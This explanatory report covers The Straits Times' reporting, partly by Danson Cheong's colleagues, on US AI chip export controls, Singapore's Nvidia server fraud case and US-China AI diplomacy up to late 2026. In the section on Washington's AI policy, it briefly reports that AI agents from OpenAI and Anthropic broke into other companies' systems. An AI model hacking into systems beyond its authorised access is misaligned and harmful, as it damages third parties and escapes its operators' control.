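# Danson Cheong and The Straits Times' reporting on US AI policy and chip controls

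## Danson Cheong, The Straits Times and its Washington bureau

Danson Cheong, a former China correspondent in Beijing, is a journalist at The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily newspaper. Since 2023 the paper has had to explain to its readers the US limits on selling artificial intelligence (AI) chips abroad and the related issue of Washington's general approach to AI. The limits apply to some foreign companies as well as American ones, so they matter to readers in Singapore and the rest of Southeast Asia.

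### Export controls and AI chips

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia is the leading US designer of these chips. Two of its products, the H20 and the H200, come up often in the dispute with China. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, and it is much less powerful than the H200. Diversion means sending controlled goods to a barred buyer through a third country or a false customer.

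The US introduced its first sweeping controls on chips for China in October 2022. According to Perth USAsia Centre's *Understanding microchips Part 2* (2024), they severely restricted exports to China of chips made with US design or technology. They also required companies that use US technology, including foreign ones, to stop supporting Chinese factories and chip designers. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, argued that America had no interest in supplying technology that China could use against it. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, added further curbs on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, and tried to close the routes through third countries. Washington has changed course more than once since then, mostly in 2025 and 2026.

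### Cheong's career

Cheong became a full-time journalist in 2014 and worked as a rookie on The Straits Times' crime beat. In *What I have learnt after a decade in news*, a column on the ethics of reporting published on 29 December 2024, Cheong (2024) described spending many mornings outside the mortuary at Singapore General Hospital, asking relatives of the dead to talk. The column does not discuss chips, but it dates the start of Cheong's career and shows that Cheong was still writing for the paper ten years later.

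Cheong's posting to Beijing is well documented, except for its exact start and end dates. Cheong and Charissa Yong, then the paper's US correspondent in Washington, presented Power Play, a monthly podcast about the rivalry between the US and China. Cheong is listed as China correspondent in the notes to the first episode, The Straits Times' *Can US-China competition save the planet's environment?* (2021), dated 21 May 2021, and again in The Straits Times' *How the US and China reacted to the 'Balloon'* (2023), from 14 February 2023. Cheong may have arrived before the first date and left well after the second.

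Cheong was both writing and broadcasting in those years. The notes to the third episode, The Straits Times' *Lovable China?*, directed listeners to "Danson Cheong's stories" and linked to an author page on the paper's website. They also pointed to a run of written Power Play articles, without naming the writers.

Most of the podcast dealt with diplomacy. The presenters talked about the prisoner swap that freed Meng Wanzhou, finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, in The Straits Times' *Dissecting impact of Huawei CFO's release on US-China relations* (2021). After President Joe Biden hosted Southeast Asian leaders in May 2022, they took up the competition for the region's favour in The Straits Times' *The US' and China’s courtship of Asean*. (ASEAN is the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the regional bloc to which Singapore belongs.)

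One episode, The Straits Times' *Chips, the 'new oil'* (2022), was wholly about semiconductors. It came out on 15 September 2022, the month before the first sweeping controls, and ran for 10 minutes and 48 seconds. Yong and Cheong began with the security of chip supply chains. They then spent almost four and a half minutes on American efforts to keep a lead and Chinese efforts to adapt, before asking whether the two countries' supply chains would separate. They turned to the rest of the world with a little over a minute left. The published outline does not attribute points to either presenter, so it does not show what Cheong personally thought of the American policy.

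A later Straits Times episode, *China, the US, and national security*, followed Xi Jinping's speech to the Communist Party's 20th congress in October 2022. The US had introduced its chip controls by then, but the episode's outline has no separate item on them. The closest the episode came to the chip question was about a minute on China's drive for self-sufficiency.

More recently, The Straits Times has credited Cheong as an executive producer on its podcasts. By early 2026 it had given Cheong, Elizabeth Khor and Ernest Luis that credit for an episode of The Usual Place. Cheong was the only executive producer credited on another episode. Cheong and the host, Lynda Hong, shared the credit for *Deepfakes, $50 intimate photos amid new digital regulations*, an episode of the paper's opinion podcast In Your Opinion. Executive producer may not be Cheong's job title, since the credit describes a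 role on a programme.

The available record indicates that Cheong covered crime, was posted to Beijing from at least May 2021 to February 2023, contributed to one podcast episode about chips, wrote a column and received some production credits. It includes no article by Cheong on US chip controls or American AI policy, and no sign of a posting in Washington. This is only weak evidence that Cheong wrote nothing on the subject, because the paper keeps some of its work behind a paywall and a China correspondent in late 2022 would have had good reason to write about chips.

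### The US bureau

Lee Siew Hua, now an editor on the lifestyle pages, set up The Straits Times' US bureau, according to the paper's *Lee Siew Hua*. Nirmal Ghosh, who had been a foreign correspondent since 1994, in Manila, New Delhi and Bangkok, later led it. The Conference Board's *Nirmal Ghosh*, an undated biography, lists Ghosh as US bureau chief, as does The Straits Times' *Has China Won?*, a podcast discussion with the former Singaporean diplomat Kishore Mahbubani about his book of the same name. At the time of the podcast, the paper advertised a network of 30 correspondents around the world.

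Bhagyashree Garekar came next, having served as US correspondent during the Bush and Obama administrations and as foreign editor in Singapore from 2020 to 2023. The date of the handover is uncertain, but it was probably 2023 or 2024, because she left the foreign desk in 2023 and won the paper's Journalist of the Year award for her reporting on the 2024 presidential campaign. Her Straits Times author page, *Bhagyashree Garekar*, listed her as US bureau chief in September 2026, and no later change of post has come to light. According to her ISOJ conference biography, *Bhagyashree Garekar*, she travels widely in the United States for a series called American Evolution.

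Most of the ten most recent articles on her page that month were about the approaching midterm elections or American history and memory. Two touched on AI: a report on voters' anger about data centres in battleground states such as Pennsylvania, and a profile of Collar AI, a start-up founded by Singapore polytechnic graduates that had won a place at the American start-up programme Y Combinator. Another examined a White House report on transshipment, the routing of goods through third countries, in this case to escape tariffs. None had chip controls in its headline. Ten headlines from an election season are a small sample, but they suggest that she covers all of American public life. A correspondent with that range will have trouble following every licensing decision at the Commerce Department, and a newspaper can use news agency stories to cover the decisions its correspondent doesn't.

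### The paper and the government

SPH Media Limited publishes The Straits Times. It has titles in all four of Singapore's official languages, including The Business Times in English, Lianhe Zaobao in Chinese, Berita Harian in Malay and Tamil Murasu in Tamil. *Ravi Velloor*, a biography of one of the paper's senior columnists by ISAS, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, describes SPH Media as Southeast Asia's biggest newspaper group.

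The Straits Times was first published in July 1845 as the Straits Times and Singapore Journal of Commerce, according to BiblioAsia, the National Library's publication on Singapore's past. Many regard it as the country's newspaper of record. Its audited average daily circulation, print and digital combined, was 364,134 in 2017, though that figure is too old to represent its current audience. Its print reach outside Singapore was small, with print runs of 2,500 for its Brunei edition and 5,000 for its Myanmar edition in 2014.

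Critics have long accused the paper of speaking for the government. Cheong Yip Seng, its editor-in-chief from 1987 to 2006 and a different person from Danson Cheong, addressed the accusation in BiblioAsia's *Negotiating OB Markers When Running the Straits Times* (2025). "OB markers", or out-of-bounds markers, is the Singaporean term for the unstated limits of acceptable public debate. He had used the term as the title of an earlier book.

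Cheong Yip Seng's defence, as he told BiblioAsia, is that talented journalists will leave a paper where they can express only the establishment's opinion, so an editor has to give them room. He credited Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, with understanding this: "If the Straits Times has no credibility, it is useless to him."

This argument is better than a flat denial because it gives the government its own reason to leave reporters some freedom. But it also implies that the paper's credibility is valuable partly because it is useful to the government, and that the room for dissent depends on leaders who share Lee's view. Cheong Yip Seng also has a stake in the argument, and he stepped down as editor sixteen years before the first sweeping chip controls.

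The current editor's career can raise the same suspicion. Jaime Ho worked in Singapore's foreign ministry from 1997 to 2013, with postings in Washington and Geneva, according to *Jaime Ho*, a biography from the energy conference SIEW. He then spent nearly a decade at the broadcaster Mediacorp before joining SPH Media in October 2022. A former diplomat may share the ministry's instincts about how to discuss a quarrel between great powers, but he may also know Washington well enough to see through an official line. His career is not evidence that anyone in government directs the coverage. The accusation has to be tested against particular articles, especially those where Singapore's own conduct is at issue, and a reader first has to know which articles the paper's journalists wrote.

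### Staff reporting, analysis and wire copy

Like most newspapers, The Straits Times mixes its own reporting with wire copy (stories it buys from agencies such as Reuters and AFP). The byline is the best guide to which is which. For example, in Khoo (2026), a *Tastemakers* staff article about a food stall, Hedy Khoo's name links to an author page on the paper's site, the photograph is credited to "ST Photo", and the page's code has a copyright tag reading "SPH".

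An opinion piece that ran a day earlier, The Straits Times' *Laws must serve Singapore’s long-term interests, fit ground realities* (2026), appears under the name of Lee Hsien Loong, Singapore's senior minister, with no link to an author page. Its copyright tag is "NONSPH", and the paper explains in an introductory note that the text is an abridged speech from a book launch. Someone who saw the text cited elsewhere as "an article in The Straits Times" could still think a journalist wrote it.

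Agency stories normally carry the agency's name, either in the byline or at the end. The dateline, the city named at the start of a report, doesn't reliably show whether a story came from an agency, since agency reporters and staff correspondents both file from Washington. The copyright tag is a useful clue, but one speech and one food article are too few examples to show how the paper tags every kind of text it buys in.

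The difference matters because agency reporters write for clients in many countries and have no particular reason to dwell on Singapore, while staff correspondents do. On 6 May 2025 Garekar (2025), in *Likely US envoy to Singapore 'has deep ties to region'*, profiled Anji Sinha, a Florida surgeon and entrepreneur whom President Donald Trump had picked as ambassador. Few clients outside Singapore would want a full article on that nomination, and the headline emphasised the nominee's connections with Southeast Asia. When a chip story has a staff byline, the paper has chosen which experts to quote and how to present what is at stake, whereas the agency has made most of those choices in the stories it supplies.

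The Straits Times' editors in Singapore decide which news agency stories to run and how prominently, and they can cut the text or write a new headline. A run of agency stories about Nvidia's sales to China is therefore decent evidence of what the editors thought readers should know, but poor evidence of how the paper's own journalists understood the policy.

The paper also uses the label "News analysis" for staff articles that interpret events as well as report them. In June 2026, The Straits Times put the label on a front-page story about a visit to Myanmar by Indonesia's top envoy, under a headline in which analysts warned of the risks. Such pieces are more useful than plain news reports to a reader who wants the paper's own understanding of American chip policy, because the writer has to take a position on why something happened and what may follow. For the same reason, they depend more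 on the writer's judgement, including the choice of which analysts to call.

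## US chip controls and AI policy in the paper's reporting, 2023 to 2026

The Straits Times has covered the chip dispute through its own reporters, outside contributors and news agencies. The staff articles found on chips all date from November and December 2026, and Cheong wrote none of them. The only stories found from 2024 and 2025 are a few from the print edition, with no visible byline.

### The Biden controls

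The October 2023 curbs used a score called total processing performance, which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Any chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China, which officials would normally refuse.

The 2022 version also depended on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by slowing that connection. The 2023 version closed this loophole. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit.

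The US chip controls were difficult to enforce. In late October 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, suspended shipments to at least two clients after it emerged that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor contained a chip made by TSMC. RSIS (2024), a Singapore school of international studies, concluded that Washington was still struggling to enforce its embargo, but that Beijing had made only limited progress towards a chip supply chain immune to US sanctions.

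Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *ASML Sees Economic Motive in US-Led Chip Curbs on China* (2024) had reported criticism of the controls from Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips. Fouquet told a conference in New York that it was "getting harder and harder" to argue that the curbs were about national security. He expected resistance to them to grow.

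Fouquet also said that the existing restrictions were slowing China's progress in chipmaking. ASML loses sales because of the controls, so his criticism of Washington's motives is unsurprising. His admission that the controls were working is more useful evidence, although it could also support the argument that no more were needed.

The Biden administration added another package of chip controls in December 2024. According to Fulcrum, the commentary site of Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, the package relied on the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington control goods made abroad if they contain American components or technology. The controls therefore covered chipmaking machines built in Malaysia and Singapore. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration issued its "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three groups and capped how many AI chips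 most of them could import.

The Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule in May 2025. The Straits Times' *China Slams US 'Bullying' Over New Chip Warnings* (2025) presented the decision as a response to countries that had complained of being shut out of technology they needed to develop AI. The story focused mainly on Beijing's anger at a separate US warning against using Chinese AI chips. Washington was now trying to influence which Chinese chips other countries used, as well as which American chips China could buy.

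### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which stopped the sales. The H20 was well under the performance limit, but its fast memory is valuable for running trained AI models. The new requirement covered chips that matched its memory speed or connection speed. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it up to US$5.5 billion.

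The Straits Times' story of 21 April 2025, *US Could Be Handing Key Chip Market to China, Warn Analysts*, opened with experts who thought the US move might backfire by encouraging innovation at Chinese firms. Jack Gold, an American technology analyst, called it "a big win" for China's attempt to build a chip business. He argued that once Chinese chips were competitive, their makers would sell them around the world, and American companies would struggle to win back lost customers.

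This story and the one about "bullying" carry no writer's name on Magzter, a digital newsstand that sells the paper's stories, while Garekar's profile of the nominee for ambassador, from the same spring, carries hers. The two chip stories therefore probably came from agencies. Their headlines and the ASML story's, three in a row, gave prominence to critics of American policy. Three stories are too few to prove a slant, but a reader who saw only these would have learned more about the drawbacks of the controls than about the reasons for them.

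Washington reversed the H20 decision in July 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China a chip well below America's best would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. The deal raised the question of why the government would allow the sales if the chips endangered national security, since the payment would not reduce that danger.

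In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200 to vetted Chinese customers, with a 25% fee for the government, but held back Nvidia's newer designs. The H200 scored more than three times the 2023 limit. Within the previous eight months, Washington had blocked a chip that scored half that limit.

No reports by the paper on the July, August and December decisions have been found. It almost certainly covered them, since they were front-page business news around the world, but who wrote the stories and whom they quoted is unknown.

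### The rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can still rent one in a data centre abroad and use it over the internet, so the chip never enters China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this.

The paper published two accounts of the rule within about seven hours, one from Reuters and one by its US bureau chief.

The Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), led with China's loss of access and Trump's departure that day for a trip that included a meeting with Xi. Its only quotation came from the Commerce Department's statement. But Reuters also said that the department's officials were scrambling to look tough after reports that they had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China, and that Lutnick was under growing pressure. It added that Trump often makes threats over technology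 before meeting Xi.

In the Reuters account, the companies that stood to suffer were Chinese. Reuters named Malaysia and Thailand as places where those companies rent chips, and listed Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as five countries where companies would need licences for the most advanced chips.

Garekar (2026) began *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* with Singapore, warning in the first sentence that the crackdown could end the region's data-centre boom. She quoted at length from a joint statement by two Singapore ministries, which were studying the measure and talking to American officials and affected companies.

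Garekar wrote that until 16 November, Southeast Asian data centres could legally supply computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The new rule covers types of hardware, including servers that contain advanced chips, and does not name brands. American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft are exempt from the licensing but local operators are not, so the industry in Singapore would operate under two sets of terms. Online retailers and social media companies have a narrow exemption.

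Her account has weaknesses too. She described advanced chips as physically barred from sale to China. This is a simplification, because Washington had approved the H200 eleven months earlier. She also gave the rule's start date as 90 days after publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, while the law firm Morrison Foerster put it at 19 November 2026. The difference is three months of business for a data-centre operator with Chinese clients, though the two dates may apply to different parts of the rule.

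Garekar's article is better on what the rule does and whom it affects outside China than the Reuters story, which better explains why Washington acted that week. The paper linked to the Reuters story from hers.

In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, a report for the technology site The Next Web, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who doubted that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had drafted the rule: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Reuters story does not mention this doubt about how Washington made the decision. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, a report for the business magazine Fortune, Ang (2026) used the same Singapore government statement as Garekar, which shows that foreign editors also considered Singapore's response newsworthy.

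A second staff report, Ng's (2026) *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, appeared on the afternoon of 17 November. It covered remarks by Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, who was at a conference in San Francisco. Both staff headlines were about the government studying the rule. That is reasonable on the day after an announcement, when officials are often the only people with something definite to report, but it meant that the paper's own reporters covered the rule mainly through the government's response.

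In *The chip war's next battleground* (2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, outside contributor Chris Miller argued that supply chains, from chipmaking tools to the rare earth minerals inside them, would become the main area of conflict. He also noted that the new rule had caused Chinese AI stocks to slump.

### A fixed limit or a rising one

The policy changes since 2023 reflect a disagreement over whether the performance limit should stay fixed as technology improves, like the score of 4,800, or rise as Chinese chips get better. A rising limit would let American companies always sell China something slightly more attractive than the local product. Supporters of the H20 and H200 sales were in effect arguing for this approach.

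The argument for a fixed limit is that American chips keep improving, so the best one China can buy falls further behind the newest every year. China could then catch up only by making its own chips, which requires advanced machinery that the controls also restrict. Fouquet's remark about slowing Chinese advances and the RSIS finding of limited progress support this view, though both date from 2024.

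There is also newer evidence that a shortage of computing power is holding Chinese companies back. Lim Min Zhang's (2026) staff opinion article in The Straits Times, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, opened with reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had capped daily use and cut off long conversations for non-paying users to save scarce computing power.

Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months. The Straits Times' sister paper, The Business Times, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the company expected to take a year or more between major models if it lost all its overseas computing. The report was based on unnamed sources.

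Roland Lim (2026), in *How will the chip loophole closure affect China's AI development?*, a video report for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, cited a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access would account for more than a fifth of China's AI computing power. The institute favours tight controls, so it has a reason to stress the size of the loophole.

Gold's argument for a rising limit is that Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei and fund its next generation of chips. Their programmers will also learn to write for Huawei's software, and because switching is expensive, the companies may never come back. Other countries may follow them once the Chinese product is good enough, so the argument concerns the world market as much as China's. A limit just above the best Chinese chip would keep those customers, and their money would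 go into American research.

The drawback is that China gets more computing power each time the limit goes up. One H200 scores between six and seven times as high as an H20 on the government's measure, and a system of many weaker chips loses some of its power in the connections between them. A Chinese developer who can buy the stronger chip therefore needs much less hardware and engineering.

The effect of selling H200s to China depends largely on whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or factories. If they lack customers, every H200 sold to China takes an order from Huawei and slows its progress. If they can already sell every chip they make, American sales add to China's total chip supply without taking orders from them.

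The evidence suggests that China has too few chip factories. Huawei would have had little reason to use a TSMC chip in 2024 if Chinese plants could have made enough good ones, and DeepSeek would probably not have turned users away in 2026 if domestic chips were plentiful. Beijing's conduct further weakens the case for a rising limit. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so Chinese companies may not buy the chips that American companies are willing to sell.

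For the next few years, the fixed limit looks like the better way to keep China behind. Gold's warning is about a longer period, so a shortage in 2026 can't refute it. The shortage may help bring about what he fears by giving Chinese companies a strong reason to pay for domestic factories.

### Washington's AI policy and the safety pact

US policy on AI itself has also shifted repeatedly. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release. That October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. By September 2026 AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems, and Trump was under pressure to act.

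Xi arrived at the White House on 24 September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi kick off state visit amid tensions over AI, trade* (2026), which has no staff byline, covered the warm welcome and an agreement to extend the two countries' trade truce to 10 January. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) focused more on the disagreement over AI, in which Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs.

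The practical result was modest. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also announced that the two leaders would use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

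Five days after Xi's arrival, Trump and the heads of the big AI companies signed an agreement over lunch. The Straits Times ran a Reuters report on it, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. The pact also covers biosecurity, according to CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Trump called the pact "almost like a constitution" and was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

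Alongside these promises, Reuters reported details that help readers judge the voluntary agreement between Trump and the companies. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good. In 2025, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who attended the lunch, and his wife, Anna Brockman, had given US$25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

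The paper also ran an article that interpreted the two White House events together, but it survives only in a summary on Newsroom America, *The Straits Times Reports Trump-Xi Summits, AI Safety Pact* (2026), which does not name the writer. According to the summary, the article described the pact as "morally binding" and predicted that Trump's planned AI czar would change little for the companies, given the competition with China. It contrasted this with Singapore's call at the United Nations for an international body to set common safety standards. It also highlighted the word "respect" in the official accounts of the summit, which Beijing had long wanted and earlier presidents had avoided for fear of losing leverage over Taiwan.

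The prediction about competition with China held up well. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, days after the rule on overseas data centres, and Miller wrote in a column for The Straits Times that they parted without extending the trade truce again.

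## Singapore and Southeast Asia in the paper's reporting on the chip dispute

Nvidia bills far more sales to Singapore than it delivers there. Many foreign companies run their Asian business from Singapore, so an office there can order and pay for chips that go straight to a data centre in another country. In early 2025, US investigators examined whether DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through third countries. Claudia Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, noted that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's third-quarter billings, more than any country except the US.

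The government answered that most of the chips had gone elsewhere. Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that Nvidia's physical deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1% of its revenue. That figure covers products sold by Nvidia and may leave out Nvidia chips that arrive inside servers built by other companies, which is how they allegedly passed through Singapore in the fraud case that followed. In November 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong acknowledged that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore are transshipped, according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* (2026).

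### The government's position

Singapore's main law on sensitive exports, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, follows lists that many countries have agreed on. The United States imposed its chip controls unilaterally. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025), Tan See Leng said that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce unilateral controls. He said Singapore still expected companies to take them into account where they applied, and did not condone firms that deliberately used their association with Singapore to evade them. Singapore Customs would help foreign investigators as far as Singaporean law allowed, he said.

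Singapore's approach lets it decline to enforce American rules without looking indifferent to them. The country needs American chips and also trades heavily with China. The minister told Parliament that the government took the same approach with all trading partners and wanted both local and international companies to have enough computing power for AI.

Singapore can still punish some evasion of US chip controls. American rules require suppliers to check who will use the chips, and a buyer in Singapore who lies to a supplier about this may commit fraud under Singapore's Penal Code, even if no Singaporean law barred the export.

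### The fraud case

On 27 February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming with fraud over purchases of servers. The investigation had started with an anonymous tip. The servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, and the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Malay Mail (2025) reported that the case involved an estimated US$390 million.

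Five weeks after the charges, Singapore Customs and the trade ministry issued a joint advisory, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025). It encouraged companies to identify their customers, screen the end users of their goods, watch for abnormal shipping routes and take legal advice where necessary. *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025), an article in the trade publication WorldECR, called the level of warning unprecedented. The advisory created no new offence, however, and the prosecution of the three men gave companies more reason to worry.

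Singapore's government restated its position in April 2026, after the US announced an indictment on 19 March over the diversion of AI technology to China. Louis Chua, a member of parliament, asked whether Washington had told Singapore of any local involvement. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, replied that it had not. "Singapore will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws," he added in his ministry's *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026). Six days earlier, prosecutors had charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, in the server case.

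In July, three companies in the Aperia Group and a fourth firm, which Li allegedly controlled, became the first companies to face prosecution in the investigation. The Singapore Police Force alleged in *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) that Wei, Woon and Lim had falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that companies in their Aperia Group would be the servers' end users. The police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

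In mid-November prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. The charges concern 917 servers that two companies linked to Shi allegedly acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) put the total at five people and six companies. It dated the new charges to 13 November, a day later than Claudia Tan did.

No report of a trial or verdict has been found. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), a report on ChinaTechNews. Part of the delay came from the prosecution's request in June 2025 for more time to get answers from overseas parties, which Hong Kong's The Standard reported in *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*.

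In a separate case, Singaporean and US investigators are examining whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, broke their countries' laws. Straits Times reporter Wong Pei Ting covered the prime minister's comments on the case in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). By then, Washington had blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms.

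Garekar reported a complaint from Singapore's home affairs ministry that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help with its investigations despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro. The complaint complicates the American view that Singapore is the weak point in enforcement.

### Court reports and ministers' statements

Fifteen Straits Times articles on Singapore or the region have been found. Six are about the server case, one is a December 2024 story about Singapore's chip industry, and one is a July 2026 analysis of US strategy. The other seven appeared between 17 November and 1 December 2026. None of the visible bylines is Cheong's.

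The paper's court reporters covered the server case long before the November rule. Samuel Devaraj (2025), in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*, reported the bail terms in March 2025. In May, Shaffiq Alkhatib (2025), in *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*, covered a hearing at which the prosecution sought a 12-week adjournment and Li's lawyer asked for a pre-trial conference instead. The legal news site Singapore Law Watch carries two further reports without a visible byline, one on amended charges in March 2025 and one on Wei in July 2026.

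Nadine Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, followed the July police statement closely, including its closing promise of "zero-tolerance". She added the anonymous tip, the servers' route to Malaysia and the American controls of 2022. Her report described the alleged lies to suppliers behind the fraud charges, but it didn't explain that Singapore does not itself enforce the American controls. Some readers could have concluded that Singapore was enforcing American law, which the government had made a point of denying.

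Claudia Tan reported the figure that had drawn suspicion to Singapore, 22% of billings, followed by the minister's answer that physical deliveries were under 1%. She did not examine the official explanation, which is normal in a short court report, though the case was about servers from other suppliers.

Five of the seven headlines after the November rule credited a named official. Three of those were about Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, who spoke in three capitals within about a week. In Manila he said that Singapore could help the US check how companies in Singapore used AI chips (Tham Yuen-C, 2026). In Beijing he welcomed Chinese investment but warned against abuse of Singapore's trusted position (Yew Lun Tian, 2026). In Canberra he said that Singapore was working with the US on enforcement.

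The offer of checks went further than the 2025 statement to Parliament, in which the government had promised to help with investigations "where appropriate". Singapore still had no duty to enforce American controls, but it was now willing to help American officials check companies on its territory.

Garekar's 1 December article, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (2026), relied mainly on a briefing by Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs. Helberg promised that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. Garekar noted that two weeks earlier Washington had put Singapore on a list of countries with a "higher-than-normal" risk of diversion, but she quoted nobody who questioned how the promise fitted with the list. She also reported Helberg's remark that the Commerce Department handles export controls. That remark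 deserved more prominence, because it means the reassurance came from a department that does not run the licensing.

### A news analysis of US strategy towards ASEAN

The July article, *Beyond tariffs, Trump’s pragmatic playbook champions US solutions for ASEAN needs*, is the best example of the paper's staff interpreting American policy for the region. In it, Garekar and Clement Tan (2026) argued that ASEAN should expect a new, hard-nosed United States. American officials would promote their country's technology as the reliable choice and would no longer treat trade and security separately.

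Garekar and Tan drew most of their evidence from Thomas Hardy, acting director of the US Trade and Development Agency, which supports infrastructure projects abroad. At a press event in Washington on 9 July, Hardy said the agency was "working to push out China and Russian technologies" in favour of American ones. As examples, Garekar and Tan reported that the agency was promoting small nuclear reactors, supporting a data facility in Ho Chi Minh City, paying for railway design in the Philippines and helping a Thai e-commerce company test American AI tools.

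These projects show that the agency is active in Southeast Asia, but they are weaker evidence that it is displacing Chinese technology there. The only completed or nearly completed replacement in the article was in Palau, where the national carrier began removing Huawei equipment in 2021. This is a poor example of a new policy towards ASEAN, because Palau is a Pacific island state outside the bloc and the work started more than three years before Trump returned to office.

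The other main source was Kevin Kim, the new US ambassador to ASEAN, whom The Straits Times interviewed in Singapore on 25 June. Kim said the US should avoid viewing everything "through the prism of US-China competition". Garekar and Tan wrote that Hardy's approach aligned with Kim's pragmatism, but the two officials seem to disagree: Hardy named Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, as suppliers to push out, while Kim played down the rivalry. This difference was the most interesting part of the interviews, but the article minimised it. Perhaps the officials were describing the same policy to different audiences.

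Besides presenting American officials' views, the analysis discussed how hard it is for Southeast Asian countries to balance the two powers. Its opening summary noted that tariffs were straining relations and pushing the region to find other partners. Neither that summary nor the list of projects mentioned chip controls. The November rule was still four months away, but Washington had already imposed and dropped one limit on the region's chip supply, and Singapore had charged four companies earlier that month. The controls bear directly on the claim that American technology is the reliable choice, since buyers also have to worry about whether Washington will keep allowing the sale.

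Three weeks earlier, Kevin Chen, a researcher at RSIS, had focused on American reliability in a CNA commentary, *The 250th birthday resolution Southeast Asia is hoping America will make* (Chen, 2026). Chen asked whether the region could depend on the US as a partner, whereas the officials Garekar and Tan cited mostly discussed whether it could depend on American equipment.

### Access, neutrality and cost

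Access to technology is the clearest regional theme in the fifteen articles, and the wording came largely from officials. The two Singapore ministries used the phrase "trusted access" in their joint statement on 16 November, Josephine Teo repeated it the next day, and Ng put it in a headline. By 1 December Helberg was talking about "trusted AI data centres". "Trusted access" suggests that access depends on good conduct, but it also depends on decisions in Washington that even a well-behaved customer can't control.

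The paper gives less attention to the pressure to choose sides. Philip Wen's news analysis from Bangkok, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (2026), came closest to the subject. He wrote that the region had attracted investors partly through its "professed geopolitical neutrality", which made it a place where American computing could meet Chinese demand. The November rule directly threatens that business.

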